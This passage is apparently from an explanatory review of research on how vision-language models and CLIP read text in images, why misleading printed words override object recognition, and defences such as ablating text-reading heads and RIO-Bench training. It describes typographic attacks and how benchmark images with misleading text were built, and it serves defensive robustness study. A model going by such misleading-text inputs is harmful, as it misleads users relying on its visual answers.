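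Suppressing late heads at random is not enough. As a control, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each set the same size as the one chosen by clarity score. On the synthetic scenes, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. On ordinary images, suppressing the random sets lowered scores by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, and by 62 in the worst case.

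Yet switching off some random sets of heads also helped a lot. The best random set in ViT-bigG raised accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 12.8 for the chosen heads. Because the researchers drew the random sets from the same late layers, some sets may have included text-reading heads.

### Random directions instead of dictionaries

An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026), suggests that finding these heads doesn't require a dictionary. The researchers computed nearly the same text attribution score with random directions in place of learned features. They used 16 directions per dimension of a head's output, or 1,024 per head in ViT-B. With 1,280 images, choosing the heads took less than a minute per model.

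They compare the method to a lottery. If p is the chance that one random direction picks out text clearly, the number K of directions needed to find at least one with probability P is:

K ≥ log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p)

If each random direction has a 1% chance of matching a concept, about 300 directions give a 95% chance that at least one does. This may not be why the method works, however, because a head's score is the average over all its random directions, including those that match nothing. For random directions, a patch's average positive attribution depends mainly on how much attention the patch gets and how far its contribution is from the head's overall output. The method can therefore probably find heads that take much of their information from text, even if no random direction matches a concept.

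The method worked about as well as the dictionaries. Average accuracy rose by 16.5 points on RTA-100 (compared with 15.7 in the November study), 27.3 on Disentangling (30.2), 20.0 on PAINT (16.5) and 19.3 on the synthetic scenes (19.0). In both studies, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about half a point on average.

The November study also compared how well different scores predicted the change in accuracy when each late head was suppressed separately. A version of text attribution without a dictionary had rank correlations of 0.65 in ViT-B and 0.40 in ViT-H, slightly better than the 0.57 and 0.35 with dictionaries. The clarity score did need dictionaries, and its correlations were 0.71 and 0.40 with one per head but 0.49 and 0.12 with one shared by all the heads in a layer. Even the best scores are only a rough guide to which heads matter in the larger model.

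### Why scrambled letters activate the heads but rarely mislead

The selected heads respond to scrambled letters almost as they do to real words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words in their November study with scrambled characters, the new ranking of heads correlated with the old one at 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. Yet scrambled words affected CLIP's answers in Stroop tests much less than real words did, and meaningless characters did little harm to object recognition in generative models.

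The two findings are about different things. The ranking shows which heads take information from letter-like shapes, while the answer depends on what those letters spell. Suppose the image embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a word part. Its match with a caption is then:

match = (object part · caption) + (word part · caption)

For a clock with "taxi" written beside it, the second term is large for the caption "taxi". If the text reads "xtia" instead, the same heads can pass on those letters, but the second term is small for both "taxi" and "clock", so the answer depends on the object. This also explains why CLIP chose the made-up word "zarp" once it was an option.

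For this to work, the heads have to pass on which letters are present as well as that there are letters, and the dictionaries suggest that they do. Liu and colleagues added 100 different words to their images and looked at the features that respond to text. For 69% of these features in the last layer of ViT-B, at least five of the ten most activating images had the same word. A head can therefore respond to nearly any text while its features distinguish between words.

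Spelling alone may be enough to produce features like these. Agrawal and Dehaene's reading networks contain units that detect a letter at a particular place in a word. Such units would respond to many strings, whether or not they are real words, and the combination of active units would identify the word.

In ViT-B, the smaller model, some of the selected heads may respond to borders in general rather than specifically to text. Adding a blank border to the images produced a ranking that predicted the heads' effects about as well as the ranking from real words. This didn't happen in ViT-H.

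A more direct test would swap the output of these heads between two images of the same clock, one with "taxi" on the note and one with "piano". If the heads encode which word is written, the model should then label the "taxi" image "piano" and the "piano" image "taxi".

### Much smaller effects in generative models

Dyslexify keeps text information out of the class token only, but most generative models use the patch vectors, which still contain it. Hufe and colleagues note this limitation. In the November study, Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the selected heads' output at every position in the vision encoders of three families of generative model. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 3,166. Without misleading text, each of these models got about 3,000 right.

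| Model | Easy, original | Easy, heads off | Hard, original | Hard, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,605 | 1,636 | 1,477 | 1,485 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2,349 | 2,416 | 2,055 | 2,109 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 2,022 | 2,019 | 1,586 | 1,584 |

On the easy questions, Gemma lost almost 1,400 correct answers because of misleading text. Switching off the heads restored 31 of them, and gating restored 48. Qwen gained a little more, but still recovered only about a tenth of its lost answers.

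It is also unclear whether the choice of heads matters. In Gemma, one random set of the same size came within five correct answers of the selected heads on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, the selected heads led to 28 more correct answers than the random ones but only eight more than the original model, so most of the difference came from the random set making Gemma worse. The researchers report no such control for Qwen, so its gain could come from weakening late heads in general.

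InternVL didn't improve, although the gate suppressed an average of about two of its nine selected heads per image. Liu and colleagues suggest that InternVL benefits less because it already resists misleading text better, but this can't be the full explanation, because Qwen resisted it better still and gained the most. They also found that retraining the dictionaries changed which InternVL heads they selected, especially in the deepest layers. InternVL may have no small set of late heads that carries the text's influence.

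Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with random directions in their July study. Average accuracy on questions with misleading text rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in three Qwen3-VL models and by 1.5 to 1.7 in two Gemma models, but by 0.2 points or less in two InternVL models. Many of these vision encoders have no class token, so the researchers scored each head by what it passed to the first patch, assuming that this patch had taken over a similar role. If it hadn't, they may have missed some important heads.

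### Comparison with pure alexia

Hufe and colleagues call their altered models "dyslexic", but pure alexia is a closer comparison. As *‘I Can See Letters but Cannot Read Sentences’* explains, dyslexia emerges in childhood, while alexia follows brain damage. In both pure alexia and ablated CLIP, reading suffers much more than object recognition, though patients and models can usually still read some words.

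Ablation also resembles the damage described in the oldest explanation of pure alexia. In 1892 Déjerine proposed that the damage stops visual information from reaching a store of word images elsewhere in the brain. Dyslexify likewise leaves the letters in the patches and blocks part of their route to the class token. But *Assessing higher-order visual functions* reports that researchers now think the damaged region processes strings of letters as well as passing information on. CLIP's text-reading heads may do some of both, since they select text patches and transform what they take from them.

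The way the researchers chose the heads limits the comparison with a stroke, which doesn't select tissue by its effect on object recognition. Their search stopped before accuracy on ordinary images could fall by a full point, so any set it found would spare object recognition. It is still informative that such a set exists, especially since random sets of heads usually did more harm to object recognition.

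Neuropsychologists also look for the opposite case, in which reading survives and object recognition doesn't, because it helps rule out the possibility that reading is just the harder task. Materzyńska and colleagues produced something like both cases in CLIP by training two projections of its final embedding. One kept 64 dimensions that were useful for spelling. With it, accuracy at matching pictures of random letter strings to the right text rose from 62% to 88%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 56.7% to 0.2%. The other kept 256 dimensions and almost eliminated this kind of reading. It lowered ImageNet accuracy to 50.4% but raised accuracy on images with added words from 33.0% to 40.6%. This is good evidence that spelling and object recognition are partly separable in the embedding, but it doesn't show that they depend on different heads.

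Pure alexia may also affect more than words. *Clinical TVA-based studies* describes four patients who no longer recognised short words better than single letters, as people normally do. Three also had trouble recognising single letters. *Don't words come easy?* reports that patients with the condition process digits as well as letters more slowly. Hufe and colleagues did not test their models on single letters or digits, so it isn't known whether ablation has similarly wide effects. They could also check whether ablation causes more errors on long words than on short ones, which would parallel patients' slower reading of long words.

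Other features of pure alexia have no real equivalent in CLIP. Patients can still write and understand speech, which shows that their knowledge of language has survived. CLIP's text encoder is unchanged by design, because the ablation only targets heads in the image encoder.

Losing fluent reading also may not remove a word's influence. A patient who can't say what a word is might still be slower to name a picture with that word printed on it. The same could be true of ablated CLIP, because its reading and object recognition were tested on different images. Researchers could find misleading words that an ablated model can no longer identify and check whether they still draw its answers away from the object.

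## Tracing written text through generative models

Hufe and colleagues point out that keeping a misleading word out of the class token may not be enough in a generative model, because the language model also receives the image patches. Before the language model generates each token, its attention heads collect information from earlier positions, including those that hold prompt text and image patches. Researchers have looked for the heads that collect written words from the patches and the layers where they do so.

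### Heads that read and heads that copy

Language models contain retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage in the prompt text and copy words from it into the answer. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same heads read text in images. The researchers hid a short sentence, such as one giving a passkey, in a long text and turned the text into a series of 2 to 12 images. They knew where the answer was, so they could mark the image patches that contained it.

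A head gets a hit for a token if the token belongs to the right answer and the head attends most to one of the marked patches while the model writes it. The score for one example is:

OCR score = answer tokens with a hit ÷ all answer tokens

If a passkey has four digits, each written as one token, a head that gets a hit for three of them scores 0.75. Baek and colleagues counted a head as text-reading if it averaged more than 0.1 over 1,200 examples and scored above 0.1 in at least 120 of them. They scored copying heads on prompt text in nearly the same way, but a copying head had to attend most to the same token that the model was writing.

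To compare the two sets of heads, the researchers divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. This gave 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B. They concluded that the sets are clearly distinct, which is too strong for Qwen, since two sets of 20 heads that share ten would score only 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. On average, reading from images also involved 91% more heads than copying from text, so even if every copying head also read images, the score would be only about 0.52.

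The score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model needs it. Baek and colleagues therefore switched off the 20 top-scoring heads of each kind and compared the results with switching off 20 random heads. These are the models' F1 scores, which measure how well the words in an answer match the right answer:

| Model and test | All heads on | Text-reading heads off | Copying heads off | Random heads off |
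|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, document images | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, prompt text (Natural Questions) | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, prompt text (HotpotQA) | 49.6 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, document images | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, prompt text (Natural Questions) | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, prompt text (HotpotQA) | 35.8 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

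Switching off the text-reading heads mainly harmed answers about document images, while switching off the copying heads mainly harmed answers from prompt text. In Qwen, but not in InternVL, the copying heads also mattered for reading images, as one would expect if the two sets overlap.

### Reading as copying

In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that reading mostly reuses the general copying heads. They asked two general models to transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas instead of finding one hidden answer. They ranked the heads by how often each attended most to the image patches showing what the model was then writing. Separately, they ranked the heads by how well each head copied text from the prompt.

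| Model | Transcribed content | Heads in both top 20s | Correlation between full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Text | 13 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Tables | 17 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Formulas | 15 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Text | 15 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Tables | 15 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Formulas | 13 | 0.81 |

Two random sets of 20 heads would share only about one head in either model. On the measure that Baek and colleagues used, these overlaps would score between 0.48 and 0.74, higher than their 0.35 for a larger Qwen2-VL model. Still, the two studies' conclusions differ more than their numbers do. Their tasks also differ. Transcription, much like copying, requires the model to find the next piece of text at every step.

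Experiments that switch off heads give mixed evidence on how much copying and transcribing text overlap. In Qwen2-VL-2B, switching off the top 20 copying heads raised the error rate for transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62, and switching off the top 20 heads for transcribing text lowered recall of a sentence hidden in the prompt from 0.91 to 0.36. In the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, switching off the top 20 heads for transcribing text had no effect on recall, and switching off 27 lowered it only from 1.00 to 0.97, although the heads for tables and formulas had much larger effects. Reading plain text, the task closest to reading a sign, therefore seems less tied to copying in the newer model.

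Huangfu and colleagues also compared the chosen heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer, because switching off any 20 heads from an important layer might do damage. In three models built for OCR, switching off the chosen heads harmed text transcription more than switching off the random ones. In PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, for example, the error rate rose from 0.021 to 0.621 with the chosen heads off, but only to 0.023 with random heads off. However, when Qwen3-VL-2B transcribed tables before any specialised training, switching off random sets did about as much damage as switching off the chosen heads.

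When the researchers fine-tuned the two general models for OCR, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads for each task stayed the same, though their relative importance changed. The prompts also changed between the tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But it suggests that extra OCR training mostly adjusts an existing mechanism instead of creating new text-reading heads.

To find out what the shared heads pass on, Huangfu and colleagues used pairs of images that differed in a single character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". They kept the heads' attention weights from the first image but replaced the information taken from the digit's patches with the corresponding information from the second. This moved the model's preference from 3 towards 8. Across 184 pairs of text images, the log-odds moved by an average of 4.48, compared with 0.66 for matched random heads and almost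 nothing when the researchers replaced information from other patches.

These heads therefore carry information about which character is on the page. But that information also reaches the output by other routes, because the swap never changed the model's answer. In the example, the log-odds of 8 over 3 rose from −11.9 to −6.75, so 3 was still more than 800 times as likely as 8.

### Reading words and naming objects

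If these heads mattered for vision in general, switching them off should also make the model worse at recognising objects. Huangfu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL-2B with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Of the three sets of heads shared by copying and reading, switching off the one linked to plain text lowered accuracy by 0.56 percentage points, and switching off either of the others lowered it by 0.22. Switching off matched random sets lowered it by 0.11 to 0.21 points on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

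That result is weak evidence about how models name objects, because a model can answer "yes" without producing the word "clock", and these heads may be the ones that produce the right word. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found evidence for this in four generative models. They printed random words on ImageNet photographs, asked the models to transcribe them, and scored each head by how strongly its output alone pointed to the written word. Switching off the top-scoring 10% of heads destroyed the models' ability to transcribe the words, while switching off the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

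The researchers then forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a different part of a picture. The model wrote "bike" when the heads attended to the word "bike", and "feathers" when they attended to a bird's wing. It still had the instruction to transcribe the word, so only the change in attention can explain the new answer.

The question can also change where the heads attend. In one cartoon frame, the two top-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to the subtitle when the model had to transcribe the text, to a mouse when the question was about the animal, and to a lifebelt when the question was about the lifebelt's colour. This is only one picture, but it suggests how a model could use text selectively. A head that turns whatever it attends to into a word could supply either "taxi" or "clock", depending on where the question directs it.

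Feucht and colleagues also used the heads' weights to edit objects in the model's image vectors. They calculated a direction for "ant" and another for "iPod", and replaced the first with the second. Qwen3-VL-2B then described a photograph of an ant as a reddish-brown iPod resting on a plant stem. The photograph contained no text, so the information these heads use must also affect how the model describes objects.

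Finding an object can also depend on a small number of heads. In four models, *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) switched off the 20 heads most involved in locating visual information. The models' accuracy at marking the position of a described object fell from 86–94% to 7–32%. If many of these are also text-reading heads, a written word and an object may compete for processing by the same heads.

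### Removing what text adds

Steinberg and Gal looked for written text in the language model's activity as a whole, not in single heads. They started with photographs of everyday scenes containing signs, labels and screens, from a collection called EgoTextVQA. For each one they made a copy in which a program had painted over the text and filled in the background. They gave both versions to a model and subtracted the activations at each layer:

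Δh = h(original) − h(text removed)

The result is what the text added to the activation. With the differences from 315 photographs, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. To remove the text from a new activation h, they subtracted the part of it that lay along the first N of these directions:

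h_new = h − Σ_i (h · pc_i) pc_i, for i from 1 to N

Here pc_i is the i-th direction, written as a vector of length 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has only two dimensions, and that text adds (4, 3) to it in one photograph, (8, 6) in another and (2, 1.5) in a third. These differences all lie on one line, so the first direction is (0.8, 0.6) and explains all the variation. For the first photograph, the calculation might be:

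| | Activation h | h · pc | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 5) | 11 | (1.2, −1.6) |
| Text painted over | (6, 2) | 6 | (1.2, −1.6) |

In the first row, 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 11, and subtracting 11 × (0.8, 0.6) from (10, 5) leaves (1.2, −1.6). Both versions end up with the same activation, so it gives later layers no information about whether the photograph contained text. But the version without text also lost 6 units, which must have come from something else in the picture. If other tasks use that information, removing it will harm them too.

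When Steinberg and Gal painted over text, the first direction explained 72.9% of the variation in layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B. When they painted over random areas without text, the first direction explained 12.3%, and removing it had almost no effect on reading. The main direction is therefore specific to text and doesn't come from the painting.

However, a single direction gives only one number per input position, which is far too little to spell a word. It may mainly indicate that text is present, while other directions encode the letters. Removing the first direction at layer 17 lowered reading accuracy by 32.0 points, and removing the first five lowered it by 53.6.

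Removing directions learned from everyday scenes also lowered reading accuracy on other kinds of images. At each model's most sensitive layer, accuracy on OCRBench, a general reading test, fell by 30.8 points in Qwen3-VL-4B and 69.0 in InternVL3.5-4B, but only 4.0 in Phi-4. On infographics, four models lost 18 to 72 points. Choosing the most sensitive layer after seeing the results exaggerates these losses somewhat, but most are too large for that to explain them.

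### How deep the reading happens

The layers where removal did most damage to reading everyday scenes varied between models:

| Model | Where image vectors enter the language model | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Input and first three layers | 8–10 and 25–26 of 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Input and first three layers | 16–20 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Input and first three layers | 17 of 36 |
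| Phi-4 | Input only | 3–9 of 32 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Input only | 2–3 of 36 |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the way images enter a model determines which of its layers process written text. A model that receives all its visual information at the input could start processing text immediately, while Qwen3-VL first has to combine features from several depths of its vision encoder. But only one model family in the comparison combines features this way, and it differs from the others in many other ways. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive layer also varied with the kind of text, from 4 for infographics to 18 for everyday scenes and 30 for OCRBench.

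In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) used a different method on Qwen3-VL-8B, cutting attention from the question and answer to the image one layer at a time. The answer drew on text written in the image between layers 14 and 30, and on the same text typed into the prompt between layers 12 and 28. Both ranges include layer 17, but each covers almost half the model. The model therefore uses the text at more layers than the one where removing a direction does the most damage.

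### Effects on counting and spatial tasks

Steinberg and Gal also gave the altered models tasks that shouldn't require reading. These are the results for the main intervention they report in each model:

| Model | Counting | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 91.4% → 95.7% | 81.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% → 93.1% | 82% → 79% | 72% → 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3% → 95.9% | 78% → 72% | 66% → 60% |
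| Phi-4 | 89.2% → 93.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 66% → 53.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 78.9% → 69.2% | 69.2% → 25.0% | 64% → 42% |

Counting improved in four of the five models. The researchers suggest that reading competes with other visual processing for space in the model's activations, so removing one helps the other.

The gains are small enough that chance could explain some of them, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions or any confidence intervals for these tests. The scores for Qwen3-VL-4B are consistent with about 185 counting questions, 200 spatial ones and 100 general ones. If so, the altered model got eight more counting questions right, four fewer spatial ones and one more general one. The spatial and general differences could easily be noise.

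Whether a net gain of eight correct answers is more than noise depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If the intervention corrected eight answers and made none wrong, a result this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, compared with about 8% if it corrected 12 and made four wrong.

Counting scores ranged from 72.9% to 98.3% across the 14 interventions tried on this model. Two tables in the paper give different results for some of these interventions. For the removal of five directions at layer 19, one table lists a counting gain of 4.8 points and the other a gain of 0.2. Small changes in the choice of layer can also have large effects. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing five directions at layer 12 raised the counting score to 95.9%, while doing the same at layer 15 lowered it to 61.0%.

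A separate test on Qwen3-VL-4B better supports the competition idea. Steinberg and Gal switched off the 93 heads in its language model that attended most selectively to text. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points and counting accuracy rose by 5.0. Switching off 93 random heads instead lowered counting accuracy by 6.8 points on average over ten draws. So switching off text-reading heads probably helps this model count, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

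All three interventions reported for Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its score on general questions by 12 to 16 points, so the 14-point loss is less likely to be due to chance. The larger model therefore seems to use these directions for more than reading, which is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that reading becomes easier to separate as models grow.

Reading may be separable from general vision in InternVL, but only after the early layers have finished processing the picture. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the two are tightly coupled, because removing the text direction at layer 2 harmed performance on every task. But in their control results, removing five directions at layers 19 to 22 lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points, about as much as removal at the early layers did, with much less effect on other tasks. Counting accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.4% and spatial accuracy from 69.2%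 to 65.5%, while general accuracy rose from 64% to 65%.

### Why the written word wins

None of these experiments asked a model about an object in a picture that also contained a misleading word. Baek and colleagues used documents and passages, Huangfu and colleagues used transcription and questions about which objects were present, and Steinberg and Gal used reading, counting and ordinary visual questions. Feucht and colleagues had suitable photographs, which showed objects with random words on them, but asked the models only to transcribe the words.

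Their method of redirecting attention could test how a written word overrides the object in a model's answer. Researchers could show a model a clock with "taxi" written beside it, ask what the object is, and select the cases where it answers "taxi". They could then force the text-reading heads to attend to the clock. If the answer changed to "clock", the word had probably overridden the object by drawing those heads' attention. If the answer stayed "taxi", the word must also influence the answer by another route, or have a stronger effect in later layers.

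A model can read a text correctly and still fail to use it, so locating the attention heads that read text doesn't show whether the model uses what it reads. Shi gave Qwen3-VL-8B images of passages with letters about 15 pixels tall. The model could transcribe the part containing the answer for 84% of the questions. On those questions, it answered correctly 66.4% of the time from its own transcript but only 55.7% from the image. Most of its wrong answers named something else in the same passage, so the errors usually came from selecting the wrong detail rather than misreading the text.

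Choosing between a word and an object may also depend on parts of the model that aren't involved in reading. Plausible examples are the features Hu found in InternVL3.5-4B, which seem to help it resist conflicting colour words. Switching them off made a conflicting word more disruptive, but it should have made the word less disruptive if the features only helped the model read.

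## What is lost when text reading is dampened

Switching off text-reading heads makes CLIP harder to mislead but much worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues measured the loss on IIIT5K, a test of word recognition. For each picture of a word, they took the candidate word with the highest similarity as CLIP's answer, first using a short list of candidates and then a longer one. The last column shows how many points the same change added on ImageNet photographs with misleading words.

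| Model | Short list, original | Short list, heads off | Longer list, original | Longer list, heads off | Gain with misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% | 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% | 20.3 |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 26.4% | 21.3 |
| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% | 22.1 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 29.4% | 16.7 |

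Accuracy fell by 8.6 to 30.5 percentage points. Every model lost a larger share of its accuracy on the longer list, probably because partial clues, such as a word's length or first letter, are less likely to single out the right word. A model reading a sign in the street has no list to choose from, so the short-list results may understate the loss.

The loss of reading ability varies much more between models than the protection gained. ViT-L and ViT-H gained almost the same protection, but ViT-L lost 30 points on the short list and ViT-H lost 12. Hufe and colleagues did not consider reading when they searched for heads, so the set they found may not be the one that harms reading least.

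### Why accuracy on ordinary photographs hides the loss

The same models lost less than one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This result gives little evidence about how well they read signs, because ImageNet tests whether a model can identify what a picture shows, and a model can answer "traffic sign" without knowing whether the word on it is STOP or YIELD. The search for attention heads also ruled out a larger loss.

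Blurring any text in the image barely changed accuracy on ordinary photographs, but a strong blur also makes words unreadable to any model. Hufe and colleagues say their altered models are unsuitable for applications that benefit from reading text. They recommend these models where the risk from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it.

Liu and colleagues' main results do not show whether an altered model can still read text. Their November study reports accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their July study adds questions about images without misleading text, on which the altered generative models' scores changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

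In the July study, the share of synthetic scenes that ViT-B labelled with the written word fell from 33.0% to 7.1%. This drop was a measure of success, but it could also indicate a loss, since someone who wanted to know what the sign said would see it as a failure. The measure isn't a reading test, though, because the object's name was also among the labels. The model may have been able to read the word but scored the object's name as a better match.

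### Two questions about the same picture

To find out whether a model uses text selectively, researchers need to test reading and ignoring text together. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench to do this in *Read or Ignore?*. They give the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs in the same scene. The car is dangerous if it can't read or if a stray word can mislead it.

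They started with TextVQA, whose photographs come with questions about the writing in them. The photographs come from a larger collection that also lists the objects in each one, so the researchers could add a question about an object to every picture. They then made copies with misleading text. A photograph of a stop sign might give these four tests:

| Question | Without misleading text | With misleading text |
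|---|---|---|
| "Which object is present in the image?" | Original photograph | "Fire hydrant" printed on it |
| "What does the sign say?" | Original photograph | "Go" printed on it |

The validation set has 3,166 photographs, each with one object question and one text question. For the object questions, the researchers took wrong answers from a hierarchy of object classes and printed one of them on the photograph. The printed word names a class closely related to the real object in the hard version and a distantly related one in the easy version. For the text questions, a language model wrote a short phrase that suited the question but contradicted the right answer.

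The added text doesn't cover any writing already in the picture. For text questions, the researchers also kept the added text away from the words that hold the answer, because even people might not know which to read if the two were close together.

Multiple-choice object questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Each text question was answered by ten people, and the model's answer scores 30%, 60% or 90% if it matches one, two or three of theirs, and 100% if it matches four or more.

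Open-ended object questions ask the model to list what it sees. CLIP's text encoder compares the answer with the names of all the object classes and finds the five most similar. The score is then:

score = (1 if a correct class is in the top five) − (1 if the misleading word is in the top five)

An answer can therefore score 1, 0 or −1. The score is flawed when the misleading word resembles the right one. If "fire hydrant" is among the five names closest to "traffic sign", a model that correctly answers "traffic sign" gets 0 even though the misleading word did not affect it.

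### Results for the original models

Waseda and colleagues tested six open models in their original form and with three defences. The first defence is the describe-first prompt from Cheng and colleagues, which directs the model to colours, shapes and composition before it answers. The other two involve further training, either on object questions alone or on both kinds of question. This table gives the average accuracy on multiple-choice object questions with misleading words:

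| Model | Original | Describe first | Trained on object questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 71.4% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3% | 78.7% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9% | 76.1% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4% | 64.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 59.2% | 73.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 93.3% |

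The next table gives the scores on text questions, first without misleading text and then with it:

| Model | Original | Describe first | Trained on object questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5 / 45.1 | 46.1 / 42.1 | 30.3 / 22.6 | 53.3 / 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.5 / 49.7 | 50.5 / 46.2 | 15.3 / 12.0 | 53.2 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6 / 78.1 | 71.4 / 68.4 | 80.9 / 72.8 | 84.3 / 85.3 |
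| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.0 / 78.9 | 72.1 / 70.3 | 68.5 / 60.9 | 84.1 / 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 65.5 / 56.2 | 70.0 / 63.0 | 58.5 / 44.4 | 81.3 / 81.7 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 72.3 / 66.3 | 71.1 / 64.6 | 35.4 / 28.3 | 68.9 / 66.5 |

Without misleading words, the original models answered 92% to 97% of the multiple-choice object questions correctly. Adding misleading words lowered their accuracy by 20 to 41 points, while misleading text lowered their scores on text questions by only 4 to 9 points. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because the questions, scoring and added text all differ. Still, a model can read well and be easily misled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest reading score, yet misleading words lowered its accuracy on objects by 31 points.

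### Describing the picture first

The describe-first prompt improved accuracy on objects in four models and reduced it in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It also lowered the text scores of every model except Llama, whether or not misleading text was present, and roughly doubled the time to answer.

This is a poor test of whether reasoning can help a model use text selectively, because the prompt tells the model to look at visual features even when the question is about a sign. A model that follows it may leave out the words it needs. A better prompt might ask the model to decide whether the question requires reading, then describe either the object or the text.

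### Training on one kind of question or both

To teach models to ignore text, Waseda and colleagues trained each one on 16,000 questions about objects in pictures that contained misleading words. This almost eliminated errors on the multiple-choice object questions but lowered every model's text scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on text questions fell from 54.5 to 15.3 even when the picture contained no misleading text.

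The researchers conclude that these models lost the ability to read. Some of the loss may instead be a habit of answering with the name of an object. When asked about the writing on an iMac, for example, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "computer monitor" after this training. A general loss of reading also fits poorly with Llama's scores, which fell on text in photographs but rose from an average of 53.6 to 64.5 on four sets of questions about diagrams, charts and documents. Waseda and colleagues take this to mean that the loss depends on the kind of image.

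Their second method uses the same number of examples, but half are object questions, in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and half are text questions. All the pictures contain misleading text of the hard type. The right response to the added word is the same in both halves, but only the text questions require the model to read the writing that was already in the picture.

They trained the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B took two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Scores improved with more data up to about 16,000 examples, the number they used, and then levelled off.

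Models trained on both kinds of question resisted misleading words almost as well as those trained to ignore text, and most kept their ability to read. Without misleading text, text scores changed by between −3.4 and +3.8 points in five models and rose by 15.8 points in Llama. With misleading text, they rose in all six models, by 0.2 to 25.5 points.

Some of these gains probably come from practice with this type of question. Llama's score rose by almost 16 points even without misleading text, so it may have learned the test's answer format. The Qwen models give better evidence of selection, because they gained 6 to 7 points on questions with misleading text while their scores on ordinary text questions hardly changed. A control group trained on the same questions without misleading text would separate the two effects.

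The gains carried over to some other tests. The first two columns below show average accuracy on Cheng and colleagues' two-option object test, and the last shows the average score on diagrams, charts and documents. Each cell gives the scores before and after training on both kinds of question.

| Model | Objects, no misleading word | Objects, misleading word | Diagrams, charts and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
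| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 → 86.3 | 62.2 → 91.7 | 29.0 → 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 86.9 → 85.8 | 48.5 → 62.5 | 32.7 → 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 → 94.5 | 73.9 → 98.0 | 85.1 → 84.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 91.7 → 96.8 | 58.5 → 96.9 | 53.6 → 72.9 |

Cheng and colleagues' test includes questions about colour and number that were not in the training, so the models must have learned more than how to answer two fixed questions. But the smaller LLaVA model lost 8.6 points when there was no misleading word, and the larger one gained much less than the other models when a misleading word was present.

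### Ignoring a word or ruling it out

The trained models may have learned to read the misleading word and reject the option that matches it, rather than ignore the word. They could have learned this because the printed word was one of the wrong options in every multiple-choice example they trained on.

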